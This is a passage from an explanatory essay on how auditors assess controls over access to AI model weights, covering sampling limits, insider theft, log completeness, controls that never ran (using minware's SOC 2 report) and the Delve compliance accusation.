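A developer could also pool weight requests with other sensitive requests. If one approval control covers 1,000 requests a year, a clean sample of 60 supports an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate for the whole group. That limit applies to weight requests only if staff treat them like the others. Staff may take more care with weight requests, or less during an outage. Littlewood and Strigini warn that it may be uncertain whether a new case belongs to the same population as the old ones, and they found no convincing measure of similarity for software.

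Pooled records may contain a deviation that the developer has since fixed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the whole history and assuming the fix changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count after the fix. Counting one deviation in nine operations raises the 95% limit from 28% to 43%. Showing a rate below 1% then takes 473 operations with only that one deviation, instead of 299 with none.

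Operations may also be less independent than the formula assumes. If seven of the nine accesses came from one data centre move, with the same engineer making each request to the same manager, they are closer to one test than to seven. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. For some systems, a growing clean record can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence, presumably because the results look like the same test repeated. This does not happen if the system might be free of faults.

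### Deviations and thefts

These figures all concern deviations from the approval rule, and many deviations, such as late approval of legitimate work, are harmless. The PCAOB ordinarily expects deviations at a given rate to lead to accounting errors at a lower rate. If, hypothetically, one deviation in 50 involved misuse, even a 28% deviation rate would mean misuse in about 0.6% of accesses. A developer would need a history of known misuse to estimate the actual proportion.

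That argument wrongly suggests that the deviation rate is an upper limit on the rate of theft. An engineer can get approval for a legitimate transfer and make a second copy during it. Two employees can also agree to approve each other's requests. In both cases the approval record is perfect, so a theft can happen in a year with no deviations.

Auditors can partly deal with this by testing related controls together. When a risk depends on a combination of controls, the PCAOB has auditors treat the combination as a single procedure. For each access, the auditor could check both the approval and whether the logs show that the engineer copied only what the request described. This would catch the second copy if the logs recorded it. It would be less likely to catch two colluding employees whose request described exactly what they took.

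### When someone chooses the moment

Insiders undermine the hypergeometric calculation much less than the other one. It requires the auditor to choose records at random, but it doesn't require deviations to be random. If an employee skips approval on the most convenient day of the year, the auditor still has a one in three chance of picking that record in a sample of three. The employee could lower that chance only by predicting the selection, for instance if the auditor always tests the latest requests.

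The formula for the failure rate assumes that failures occur by chance at a steady rate. But an insider may follow every rule for eight years and break one in the ninth, after a bribe or a dispute with the company. Someone waiting for a chance to steal has the same record as an honest employee until the theft. Even 299 clean approvals would be weak evidence of how someone will act when given a strong new motive.

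Insiders also hide what they do. If the auditor has only an even chance of recognising a disguised deviation in a record, a sample of three out of nine finds it 17% of the time, and a complete test finds it 50% of the time. Even a clean complete test therefore no longer proves that no deviation occurred. Running more tests does not solve this problem in software either. When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they noted that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, but that confidence then depended more on other doubts, such as whether the test equipment was trustworthy.

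*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses game theory to model audits of people who respond to them. In its example, a hospital checks whether employees have misused patient records, and commits to a probability of checking each record and to a penalty. The model assumes that the employee knows both and chooses the violation with the best expected payoff, so it still applies if the hospital publishes its audit strategy.

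In the model, an employee gains less from a violation if an audit finds it, even before the penalty. This may not be true of stolen weights, because the thief keeps the copy whether or not the audit finds the theft, so only the penalty deters. If the auditor tests three of nine records, the expected penalty is a third of the full one, so the full penalty must be more than three times the gain to deter the theft. If the auditor tests all nine and would recognise the violation, the full penalty need only exceed the gain. Even that may not deter an employee who plans to leave the country with the weights.

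The model is also a reason to check records of the most tempting kinds of access most often, such as access to an unreleased AI model. But according to the AICPA chapter, a sample should be free from selection bias if it is to represent the population, so a clean result from hand-picked records can't be extended to the untested records. With nine accesses, the auditor can avoid this trade-off by testing them all.

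Later work makes these models more realistic but not precise. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows for several inspectors who can each check only some kinds of violation. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) uses game theory to decide which database alerts to investigate. Its method beat the natural alternatives in experiments, but the paper reports uncertainty about how much that result depended on the model's inputs.

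### The auditor's reply

An auditor would probably not base an opinion on three records alone. The AICPA chapter says audit conclusions usually rest on several procedures, including interviews, observation and following a transaction through the system. At the developer, the auditor could inspect the settings that are supposed to block anyone without approval and watch an engineer request access.

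This is a good reply when the other evidence is strong. In the earlier example, most of the assurance came from the auditor's 90% confidence in the software, and the nine records reduced the remaining doubt. The reply is weaker when approval depends on people's habits and the other evidence is only what they say about those habits.

The auditor can also point out that the opinion is not a forecast. METR's Type I report says that conclusions about its controls may not hold in future, because conditions may change or compliance "may deteriorate". The hypergeometric calculation is the relevant one for an opinion on a past period, so the 28% limit is not a criticism of an auditor who tested all nine approvals and found them in order.

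Customers, though, usually want to know whether their supplier is safe now. OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) covers August to October 2024, so a customer reading it in 2025 had to judge whether the controls were still working. Littlewood and Strigini recommend stating such a judgement as a claim with a level of confidence. Nine clean approvals, with no other evidence, support 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 28%, 50% confidence that it is below 7.4%, and only 9% confidence that it is below 1%.

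## Whether the record of weight access is complete

An auditor who tests all nine recorded accesses at the invented developer learns nothing about a tenth that nobody recorded. *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023)* (2023), a standard on audit evidence from IAASA, Ireland's audit regulator, similarly states that testing payments for authorisation gives less reliable results when the list of payments is incomplete. It also states that more evidence may not make up for poor evidence, so testing nine records instead of three does not correct a list that should have had ten.

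### What auditors must establish about a client's list

Auditors call a list that the client supplies "information produced by the entity". The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires them to test either the accuracy and completeness of such information or the client's controls over both, and to check that the information is detailed enough for the purpose. A list of approvals with dates but no times, for example, could not show whether approval came before access began.

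SOC 2 auditors work under similar expectations. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide has ten paragraphs on the reliability of information from the organisation under examination, according to the contents list on the bookseller World of Books' site. AICPA staff explain in the Journal of Accountancy that the proposed revision of section 205 would require an auditor to have evidence that information is accurate and complete for an examination, but not for a review, which gives less assurance.

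Schneider Downs' *IPE assessment best practices* describes two ways a list can be incomplete. The system may hold incomplete data, or its data may be complete but the client's extract may leave some out.

Problems with the extract are easier to check for. *SOC 2 Challenges*, a guide by Moschella from the accounting firm Keiter, describes three kinds of evidence. The auditor asks for a screenshot of the dates and filters if the client used a report screen, or for the text of the query if the client wrote a custom one. If neither will do, the auditor watches the client run the report. In an audit of a calendar year, the auditor would see at once that a report ending on 31 October is missing two months.

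BDO's *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)* adds that someone may have changed the query during the period or edited the spreadsheet after exporting it. The auditor can deal with the risk of later edits by watching the export and keeping the exported file.

The PCAOB cautions that observation shows only what happened at that moment, and that people may behave differently when watched. These limits matter less when an auditor watches someone run a query than for most controls, because only that run needs to be correct. However, even a correct query will miss any access the system did not log.

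### Why the direction of the test matters

Financial auditors have long dealt with the same problem when companies understate their debts. An auditor who checks the debts in the ledger can find errors in them, but cannot find a debt that the company left out. IAASA's standard therefore lists other records to check, such as payments made after the year ended, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. BDO distinguishes source-to-report testing, which checks completeness, from report-to-source testing, which checks accuracy.

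Moschella applies this to a common SOC 2 control, the removal of departing employees' access. The auditor could take the list of departures from payroll or from the ticketing system used to notify the IT team. If a manager forgot to open a ticket, the departure won't be in the ticketing system, and an auditor relying on that list will miss the failure the test is meant to find. Moschella calls this a bias in favour of passing the test and prefers payroll.

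Approval tickets for weight access have the same bias. An engineer who reads the weights without asking creates no ticket, so a test that starts from tickets will miss that read however careful the auditor is. The storage system should log the read whether or not anyone approved it. An auditor can therefore find unauthorised access only by starting from the system's logs and then looking for the matching approvals.

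Ticket lists are still likely to be the default because compliance teams already have them. Strike Graph names twelve lists that auditors commonly request, including lists of employees, vendors, software changes and security incidents, but none of the twelve shows who read sensitive files.

### A full test of privileged weight access

The auditor of the invented developer could start with the nine tickets, look for each access in the storage log, and compare the person, the model, the times and the amount of data with what the second employee approved. This finds problems with approved accesses, such as an engineer starting before the approval came through, keeping access after the work was finished, or copying two models when the request named one.

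This first step also tests whether the log is complete. If the engineer clearly did the work but the log has no record of it, the log has a gap. Finding all nine accesses is encouraging, but a sample this small can only rule out, at 95% confidence, that the log misses more than 28% of such accesses.

Next, the auditor works in the other direction. The developer extracts every read of the weights over the 12 months, which produces millions of entries, nearly all of them automated loads by servers. Filtering those out is the most delicate step in the test, because a filter that drops everything done under a server's account would also drop anything a person did under that account. The auditor should therefore get the list of excluded accounts, confirm that each belongs to an approved server, compare the loads with records of servers starting up, and seek an explanation for any load without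 a matching start.

Suppose ten accesses by people remain, and nine match the tickets but one does not. The PCAOB requires an auditor to resolve such an inconsistency between sources. If the unmatched access turns out to be software running under an engineer's name, there was no privileged access. If an engineer did read the weights without prior approval, the auditor has found a deviation, and the result changes from no deviations in nine accesses to one in ten.

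The auditor can also start from the key-service log. The developer encrypts its weights, so anyone who takes the file from storage also needs the key service to decrypt it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a set of audit procedures for companies that develop AI models, calls for timestamped records of each key's creation, use, rotation and destruction. It also includes a check by auditors that the records link each use to a particular model. With such records, the auditor can list every decryption by anything other than an approved server and look for the matching ticket. One use of a key can unlock many files, so the totals may not agree with the storage log, and it is better to match entries by person and time.

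Network logs provide a third, because the auditor can look for large outgoing transfers that no ticket explains.

| Starting point | What the test can find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval tickets | Approved access that went wrong | Access that nobody requested |
| Storage log | Reads without approval | Reads of copies kept elsewhere |
| Key-service log | Decryption without approval | Use of weights that someone has already decrypted |
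| Network log | Large transfers without approval | Access in which the weights stay inside the network |

Matching every log entry to a ticket may be feasible in a routine examination, although IAASA's standard describes testing every item as unlikely for controls. The PCAOB gives one example of when testing every item might suit, which is a procedure that software can apply to the whole population. Matching log entries to tickets is such a procedure. Most of the effort goes into understanding the logs well enough to trust the match, and most of that work would carry over to the next year.

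### What weakens the logs

Starting from the logs helps only if the logs are sound. The most serious weakness is an administrator who can both read the weights and alter the record of that access. Moschella says that people who can release software should not also be able to change the release logs. The same separation makes sense for weights, with a different team or an outside company keeping the logs.

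The auditor can compare a list of the people who can read the weights with a list of those who can change the logs or turn logging off. Anyone on both lists is a problem, because they could read the weights and hide it. The lists need to cover the whole period, and Moschella notes that many systems, including Microsoft's widely used Active Directory, cannot on their own report how access changed during a year. Some companies save a list every week and combine them. These lists might miss an administrator who gained and lost log access between two saves, so a tool that records each change provides much better evidence.

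The other safeguard is tamper-evident storage. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check for append-only storage, to which people can add entries but not change or delete them, and for cryptographic checks that expose later changes. It asks for such storage only "where feasible", but it is hard to see why it would not be feasible for a log of access to weights. These measures protect only the entries that reach the store. An administrator who can change the logging settings could stop the system from writing an entry, so control over those settings matters as much as control over the logs.

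An accurate log can still be incomplete if it covers only the monitored store, because backups, test systems and researchers' machines may also hold copies of the weights. The safeguard is to inventory every copy and log access to each. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors take an inventory of models from the developer's registries and check it against training job logs and deployment records. This should find a model that the developer trained but forgot to register. It is less likely to find a copy that someone made by hand, because no training job or deployment produced it.

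The auditor can use the tickets to help test the inventory. If one of the nine approvals was for copying a model to a new data centre, that data centre should appear in the inventory, and its storage log should be part of the test. The auditor could also ask the developer's cloud provider to confirm which storage accounts the developer holds. IAASA's standard describes such confirmations as a way to get evidence that something does not exist, for example an undisclosed side agreement with a customer.

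Short log retention can make most of a year impossible to check. The *2024 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2024) from ContractPodAI, which sells contract-management software, covers the 12 months that ended on 30 September 2024 and includes a management assertion dated 7 October. If a company with the same dates kept its storage logs for 90 days, the logs available on the day it signed would go back only to about 9 July. The auditor would have only the tickets for the first nine months of the period.

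An incomplete record of weight access can't be fixed afterward. Under IAASA's standard, the auditor may need to ask the client to keep some information, or do the audit work while that information still exists. For weight access, that means agreeing on log retention before the audit period starts, or collecting the logs every quarter.

Logs can also have gaps because the system was not recording. Moschella points out that firewalls generally can't list changes to their settings unless optional logging is switched on. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines have auditors check whether logs cover access to weights at all, whether they include failed attempts, whether any entries are missing, and whether someone gets an alert when logging stops.

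If servers load weights automatically around the clock, an hour with no loads in the log probably means that logging failed, so the auditor can look for such hours and ask what happened. This works only if the same logging covers people and servers. A developer that logs them separately needs another regular signal, such as a scheduled test read that triggers an alert if it is missing from the log.

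Auditors should also check that timestamps agree across systems, as the Cloud Security Alliance asks them to. If the ticketing system's clock runs ten minutes behind the storage system's, an approval given five minutes after access began will appear in the records to have come five minutes before.

### What reconciliation cannot settle

A second log helps establish that the record is complete only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose each of two logs misses one access in ten. If they fail independently, both miss the same access one time in 100. If all the failures come from outages in a collection system they share, both logs miss the same accesses and the second adds nothing. Agreement between them would then not be evidence that the record is complete.

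The invented developer could have this problem in several places. One administrator might control the storage log, the key-service log and the network log. None of the three would record access to a forgotten, already decrypted copy on a machine outside the monitored network. The best additional source is therefore one that works differently, even if it is cruder. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests checking whether records of people entering a data centre can be matched with model access, which might reveal a visit with no corresponding entry in the software logs.

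The auditor could also use records from the cloud provider, since the PCAOB regards evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable. If the developer downloads the provider's log and passes it on, the auditor must, under *AS 1105*, test whether the developer modified it or test the developer's controls over handling it. Getting the log directly from the provider avoids the need for this testing, but the provider may have recorded only what the developer configured it to record.

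The auditor largely decides how thoroughly to check the record. Even the stricter PCAOB standard lets auditors test controls over the information instead of the information itself. An auditor could reasonably confirm only that logging was on and that few people could change it, without tracing any entry back to a ticket. GAO, the US government's audit office, likewise calls its approach to data reliability "flexible" and "risk-based". The SOC 2 criteria add little detail. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* quotes CC6.2 to show how general they are. CC6.2 calls for organisations to authorise users before giving them access, but doesn't specify how to establish that nobody got in another way.

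The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are far more specific about AI developers, but they do not bind SOC 2 auditors, and they too tell auditors to use professional judgement. Compliance software can also miss gaps in the record. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* warns that automated platforms may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it is effective. For example, a platform might correctly show that logging is enabled on the main weight store while a second store has no logging.

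A customer who can read the full report may be able to tell how thoroughly the auditor tested the record, because the AICPA's guide covers how to describe tests of the organisation's information. If the auditor only inspected the query that produced the list of approvals, the test checked how the list was extracted but not whether any access went unrecorded. It would be much stronger evidence if the report said that the auditor traced entries in the storage and key-service logs back to approvals, particularly if it named the stores those logs covered and the months for which they were still available.

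## What reports say when a control had no occasion to run

A complete record can also have no entries. The invented developer had no incidents involving weights in its 12 months, so its response team never used the incident response plan, and the service auditor has no use of the plan to test. The plan is a *non-operating control*, one that never ran in the period because nothing happened that required it.

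The auditor can read the plan and check that there was no incident, but neither step shows whether the team would follow the plan while someone was copying the weights. The formula used earlier for the chance of another clean operation gives 1/2 when the control has never run, so a year without incidents does not change the estimate of an observer who knows nothing else.

### How the AICPA treats these controls

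The AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2018), mentioned earlier, covers controls that had no occasion to run in paragraph 3.156. In the contents list on World of Books, the heading refers to controls that "Did Not Need to Operate", and the guidance on deviations starts in the next paragraph. The guide's *Subject Index* also lists paragraphs 4.86 to 4.88, which cover the auditor's report. They come at the end of a group of model paragraphs about material deficiencies, so the AICPA apparently thinks readers may need to know that a control did not operate, even though nobody failed to apply it.

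In practice, the auditor confirms that the triggering event did not happen, does not test the control's operation, and says so in the report. Management discloses the same in its assertion. The auditor can still issue an unqualified opinion.

This treatment is right only if the event did not happen, and an empty list of operations does not prove that. If the invented developer's records showed no key rotations in 12 months, the control was due to run four times and never did. If there are no approval tickets but the storage log shows that an engineer read the weights, the approval control should have run and failed to. An auditor who looked only at the tickets would wrongly report that the control had no occasion to run.

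Spieler's *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a Strike Graph help page, explains what clients should provide when they have no sample to show. For a Type I audit, a policy or technical setting that shows what would happen is normally enough, along with a text file stating that the event has not occurred yet. Type II auditors generally want more than a written statement. That is reasonable, because the organisation under examination writes the statement itself and could easily claim that nothing happened.

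### Nine controls at minware

minware sells software that analyses how engineering teams spend their time. minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* covers October 2024 to September 2025, and the accounting firm CBIZ CPAs signed it on 1 December 2025. The company has nothing to do with model weights, but its report is a good example of how an auditor handles a year in which little happened.

The report lists 79 controls. CBIZ found no exceptions in 70 of them and marked the other nine "Control did not operate", giving a reason for each.

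| Control | What did not happen | What CBIZ checked |
|---|---|---|
| CC2.2.3: approve changes to internal controls and tell staff | A change to internal controls | List of control changes |
| CC2.3.1: agree changes to confidentiality terms with partners | A material change to the terms | The CEO's answer |
| CC2.3.2: tell outside users about control changes that affect them | A change to internal controls | List of control changes |
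| CC4.2.1: report control failures to management and track the fixes | A change to internal controls | Control tracking records |
| CC6.2.2: revoke access when someone leaves | A departure | List of employees |
| CC6.5.2: wipe equipment before disposal | A disposal | Log of repurposed equipment |
| CC7.3.2: document, assess and resolve reported security issues | A security incident | List of security incidents |
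| CC9.2.3: follow up problems found in vendor reviews | A problem in a review | Reviews of a sample of critical vendors |
| CC9.2.4: confirm that former vendors removed confidential data | The end of a vendor relationship | List of vendors |

CBIZ's wording, "Control did not operate", is much clearer than "No exceptions noted", which a reader would take to mean that the auditor had tested the control and found it working. Each entry also names the event that did not occur and describes how CBIZ looked for it. For almost all nine entries, CBIZ looked at a record as well as the written policy.

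The quality of that evidence varies. For changes to confidentiality terms, CBIZ read the template agreement and asked the CEO to confirm that minware had signed no recent non-disclosure agreements and modified no terms. Elsewhere in the same report, CBIZ inspected a non-disclosure agreement signed by the company's only new hire. The two are consistent if the CEO meant agreements with business partners, but a list of signed contracts would have removed any doubt.

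If the list of employees contains only current staff, it cannot show on its own that nobody left, so payroll records that include leavers would be better evidence. CBIZ describes general procedures for checking that the client's lists are complete, such as inspecting the query and tying the data back to its source. It says it uses a combination of these procedures "where possible", but in the entry for departures it does not specify which ones it used.

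CBIZ based its conclusion about vendor problems on a sample of vendor reviews. A review that CBIZ did not select could still contain a problem, so a clean sample supports "few occurred" more strongly than "none occurred".

The entry for control failures has a more basic flaw, because the reason given does not match the control. The control requires minware to report control failures to management and track the fixes. CBIZ marked it as non-operating because there had been no changes to internal controls. But a control can fail in a year when nobody changes it, and a failure that led to no change would be a particularly good reason to check whether anyone had reported it. CBIZ also read the internal audit report and committee minutes for this test and may have seen that no controls failed, but its stated result does not establish that.

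The entry on security incidents is the most relevant to model weights. The control applies to "reported security issues", which minware must document, assess for impact and follow until they are resolved. CBIZ checked the list of security incidents and found none, but not every reported issue is an incident. The SOC 2 criteria describe an organisation analysing anomalies to see whether they are security events, then evaluating those events to see whether they are incidents. If an employee reported a suspicious email and a colleague investigated it and found it harmless, the control ran, but the email would not appear on a list of incidents.

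minware had plenty of places where such issues might start. It uses a threat detection service, a tool that manages monitoring alerts, and a help desk, and it expects customers to notify it of any suspected breach. In other tests, CBIZ looked at recent monitoring alerts and the threat detection log, to confirm that the tools were working. The report describes no test that traced an alert or a customer's complaint forward to see how minware had classified it. That test would have been the equivalent of starting from the storage log instead of the approval tickets.

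None of this suggests that minware hid anything. It hired one person all year and reported no significant changes to its system, so a year without departures, disposals or incidents is quite believable. At a company with a thousand employees, an entry showing no departures would be a reason to doubt the list.

### Why the opinion was still clean

CBIZ concluded that "the controls stated in the description operated effectively throughout the period", which cannot be literally true of nine controls that never ran. In the same sentence, however, CBIZ tied effectiveness to reasonable assurance that minware achieved its security commitments, and it gave its opinion "in all material respects". CBIZ therefore had to judge whether the other evidence was enough for each criterion.

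Other controls under the same criterion can provide that evidence, depending on what they do. CC6.2 covers both authorising new users and removing access that is no longer authorised. minware's control for removing access when someone leaves never ran, but CBIZ tested an annual review of everyone's access. That review is a partial substitute because it would catch a former employee's account, though perhaps months late. CBIZ also tested the approval of access for the one new hire, which is not a substitute because an organisation can approve access carefully and still fail to remove it.

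The AICPA guide's table of contents has separate headings for criteria that need multiple controls and for multiple controls that serve the same criterion. The difference matters when a control had no occasion to operate. If either of two controls would be enough, evidence on one can support the criterion. If the criterion needs both, the auditor has no evidence on the control that didn't operate and has to rely on the fact that nothing happened.

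The criteria on responding to incidents are an example of the second kind. CC7.4 calls for an organisation to respond to identified incidents by "executing a defined incident response program", and CC7.5 for it to recover from them. minware lists the same three controls for both: written procedures, the handling of reported issues, and an annual test of the procedures. Only the handling of reported issues involves a real incident. Since minware identified no incidents, CBIZ had only the written procedures and a tabletop exercise to examine. For an opinion about the past year, it is fair to conclude that minware met both criteria, because there was no incident it failed to respond to. That conclusion is much less useful to a customer who wants to know how minware would cope with a breach.

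For the nine controls that never ran, the Type II report provides roughly what a Type I report would, which is evidence that the controls are sensibly designed. It adds a finding that the events that would have triggered them did not occur.

### What a reader of the opinion would notice

CBIZ noted the controls that did not operate in an *emphasis of matter* paragraph, which highlights something without changing the opinion. The paragraph refers readers to the table of tests for "certain controls" that did not operate, and names only one criterion, CC6.5, on the disposal of equipment. It does not mention departures or incidents.

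The nine controls support 11 of the 33 security criteria, because minware uses some of them more than once. CBIZ doesn't explain why it named only one criterion, CC6.5. It may have done so because CC6.5 had the least remaining support. With no disposals, CBIZ could test only whether minware had a disposal policy and checklist, whereas there was at least an exercise under CC7.4 and an access review under CC6.2. That reasoning would be defensible, but readers would have to infer it from the table.

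Management's assertion is also hard to follow. minware states that the controls in its description operated effectively throughout the period, but in the next item it states that the controls for CC6.5 "did not operate" because the circumstances for them did not occur. The second statement is too broad, because CBIZ tested one of the two CC6.5 controls and found no exceptions. It also omits the eight non-operating controls listed under other criteria.

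A customer who reads the whole table would notice the untested controls, because CBIZ repeats the same phrase nine times, but one who reads only the opinion would think old laptops were the only untested area. The emphasis paragraph is on page 9, and the result for security incidents is on page 41. The entries for CC7.4 and CC7.5 only refer back to the three controls under CC7.3, so even a reader who goes straight to the incident response criterion has to look elsewhere to learn that minware had no incident to respond to.

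A public SOC 3 report would make this worse because it leaves out the table of tests. If minware had published one with the same assertion and opinion, readers would have seen only one of the nine controls. Similarly, an auditor's opinion on an AI developer could mention equipment disposal while the unpublished table records that nobody has yet used the plan for stolen weights.

### The length of the period

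A control is more likely to have an occasion to run when the audit covers a longer period. If events happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in a period is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the expected number a year and *t* is the length of the period in years. For an event expected twice a year, a three-month period averages half an event, so the chance of none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Over 12 months the average is two, and the chance of none falls to 14%.

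The periods covered by published reports vary this much. A report from the travel company ATPI (2025) covers the three months from December 2024 to February 2025. The managed IT services company ANS has one report for the six months from February to July 2023 (ANS, 2023) and another for the 12 months to July 2025 (ANS, 2025). The table lists these three reports with minware's and two mentioned earlier, from OneMeta and ContractPodAI, and gives the chance that a period of each length contains no event.

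| Period | Published examples | 1 expected a year | 2 a year | 4 a year | 9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | ATPI (December 2024–February 2025), OneMeta (August–October 2024) | 78% | 61% | 37% | 11% |
| 6 months | ANS (February–July 2023) | 61% | 37% | 14% | 1% |
| 12 months | ANS (August 2024–July 2025), minware (October 2024–September 2025), ContractPodAI (October 2023–September 2024) | 37% | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

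These calculations use hypothetical events and do not describe what happened at any of the companies. They show how much a report can depend on the length of the period it covers. Suppose an organisation has nine controls that each respond to a different event, and each event happens twice a year on average. On average, a three-month report would list five or six of the nine controls as non-operating, and a 12-month report would list about one.

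Events at an AI developer are likely to come in clusters, which makes empty periods more common than in the table. If the invented developer's nine accesses were independent, the chance of none in a given quarter would be 11%. But if engineers needed access for about three separate projects a year, with several requests for each, the chance of an empty quarter would depend on the number of projects and would be e^(−0.75), or 47%.

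A scheduled control may not run during a short audit period only because it was not yet due. An annual exercise held on an arbitrary date has about a one in four chance of falling within a given three-month period. A customer who receives a report covering three months can reasonably ask when the exercise last took place, because the auditor may have had no reason to check.

A longer period reduces the number of empty entries and makes each remaining one more informative about the list it is based on. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's incident list is useless because nobody fills it in, and expects a company of that kind to have two incidents a year. If a three-month report shows no incidents, the chance that the list is useless rises only to about 15%, because a short period without incidents is normal. If a 12-month report shows none, the chance rises to 45%,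 which should worry the reader.

This reasoning fails for very rare events, including those that matter most for weights. If the reader expects one theft of weights in ten years, a 12-month report that lists no theft raises the chance that the list is useless from 10% to only 11%, because the reader would expect no entry whether or not anyone keeps the list properly. To learn whether the list works, the auditor needs more frequent events that go through the same process, such as alerts that staff investigated and dismissed.

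Organisations can also ask to extend or modify the audit period. The AICPA guide has 12 paragraphs on such requests, and the *Subject Index* shows that four of them deal with deficiencies in the original, extended or modified period. The AICPA was presumably thinking of clients who might move the dates to escape a bad result. But if a developer plans to move its weights to a new data centre in the month after a three-month period ends, a longer period would let the auditor test the approval control in use.

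### What hundreds of reports can show

A single report with no incidents is unremarkable. A larger collection of reports can show patterns that no single report could, but it also raises other problems.

KPMG (2024) analysed more than 400 assurance reports issued over three years in many industries. They include SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports and several British and international equivalents. The number of SOC reports issued by KPMG's British firm rose by more than 80% over the period. A benchmark of this size can show which kinds of controls tend to produce exceptions, and a developer might use it to decide where to replace human steps with software.

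A count of exceptions is a poor guide to controls that rarely run. An exception can only arise when a control has an occasion to operate, so a plan that nobody used in three years adds no exceptions to the count. If nine out of ten exceptions came from manual controls, this would not show that manual controls fail nine times as often as automated ones, because there might be many more manual controls or auditors might test more operations of each. Comparing failure rates would require the number of operations tested, and comparing readiness for rare events would also require the number of controls that never ran.

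The second collection is the subject of an accusation against Delve, a startup that sells compliance software. In March 2026 the anonymous deepdelver, in *Delve* (2026), accused the company of faking its customers' compliance. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the accusation is that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, another security standard, and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks.

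Part of the case concerns the same statement that minware's auditor made about incidents. ComplianceHub describes "zero security incidents across 259 organizations" over periods of several months, and concludes that the zero was a template value nobody had updated.

Delve disputes the accusations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company says the reports resemble one another because they use standard industry templates. This is a good explanation for much of a SOC 2 report. METR's and minware's reports, for example, come from different accounting firms but contain identically worded warnings about the circumvention of controls and about compliance that "may deteriorate", which is no reason to suspect either report.

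A template cannot explain identical facts, though. The number of incidents is a fact about a particular company, like minware's one new hire, and should vary between companies. How much it should vary depends on what counts as an incident. If each of the 259 companies averaged one recordable incident every ten years, and each report covered six months, the reports should have recorded about 13 incidents in total. The chance of none would be roughly one in 400,000. If "incident" meant only a serious breach that a company suffers once a century on average, the expected total would be 1.3 and the chance of none would be 27%.

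The zeros are strong evidence that something was wrong if the companies used an ordinary definition of an incident, and weak evidence if they used a very narrow one. Even with an ordinary definition, the zeros do not show who was at fault. Companies might have had no working process for recording incidents, or staff might have dealt with problems informally. Either would be ordinary bad practice that an auditor should have caught. Someone might also have filled in the answer in advance, which would be fraud. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the companies' underlying records, such as alerts and support tickets from the same months.

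After the accusation, the customers Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms, Inc. reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve, which had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, left the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Captain Compliance sells compliance services itself, and its account is hostile. Delve's departure also does not prove the claims about its audits. IANS warns that if the certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

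An AICPA peer reviewer who compares several of a firm's files might notice a pattern like this, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has been watching high-volume firms that use outside platforms. A customer with only one report can't make that comparison, but can look for details that would be hard to copy from a template. minware's report includes the single new hire, a separate reason for each of the nine non-operating controls, and the record CBIZ consulted for each one. Even the mismatched reason for control failures lets a reader see what CBIZ checked and disagree with the conclusion, which a bare "no incidents" would not.

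### An unused plan for stolen weights

If the invented developer listed a separate control for incidents involving weights, the auditor would have to report that it did not operate. The developer could instead list one control for all incidents. If staff had handled a few phishing emails and a lost laptop during the year, the auditor would test those responses and write "No exceptions noted". That result looks better but reveals less about how the developer would handle weight theft, because dealing with a lost laptop is little preparation for discovering that someone has copied a multi-terabyte file.

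Approval of weight access has the same problem. A single approval control for all sensitive requests will operate in every quarter, even one when nobody asked for the weights. With a separate control for weight access, the report will show when there were no requests, which will happen more often as the developer reduces access. If accesses fell from nine a year to two, the share of three-month reports with no approval to test would rise from about 11% to about 61%. A customer should not count a quarter without approvals against the developer, since rare access is safer than frequent access, but should look elsewhere for evidence that the approval step works.

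The reliability of a finding of no incidents also depends on whether the developer would have detected one. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that someone steals the weights, and the developer's monitoring would reveal half of all thefts. After a year with no recorded incidents, the chance that a theft took place is still about 1%. If the monitoring would reveal 90% of thefts, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The entry in the report would be identical in both cases, and the auditor could not tell them apart by inspecting the incident list more carefully.

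The auditor would learn more by checking how the developer resolved every alert about weight storage or large outgoing transfers during the year. Suppose staff closed all 40 such alerts as harmless. If the auditor agrees with every decision, that supports the claim of "no incidents", at least for thefts that set off an alert. If staff closed a dozen of them without looking, the claim has very little support. Checking the alerts also lets the auditor test part of the incident process in a year with no recorded incidents, because each investigation is an operation of the control that decides what counts as an incident.

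Even if the developer renews the report every year, the response plan may never be tested by a real incident. If incidents involving weights happen once every ten years on average, there is a 61% chance of none in five years. In that case, the developer would have five clean, accurate reports in a row and a response plan that no one had ever used in a real incident. The auditor could show this by adding the date the control last ran, or a note that it never has.

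## Testing the mechanism: automated enforcement and key rotation

When software enforces a control, the auditor can test the software's rule instead of counting how many times it ran. If the software always applies the same rule, one correct result and proof that nobody changed the rule can cover the whole audit period.

Strike Graph uses a sample of one for automated controls, regardless of a control's frequency or risk. One item is almost worthless as a statistical sample, so the argument for it depends on software behaving consistently. Unlike an employee, who may forget to check an approval, a program that refuses an unapproved request once will refuse the same request again unless someone has changed the program, its settings or its data.

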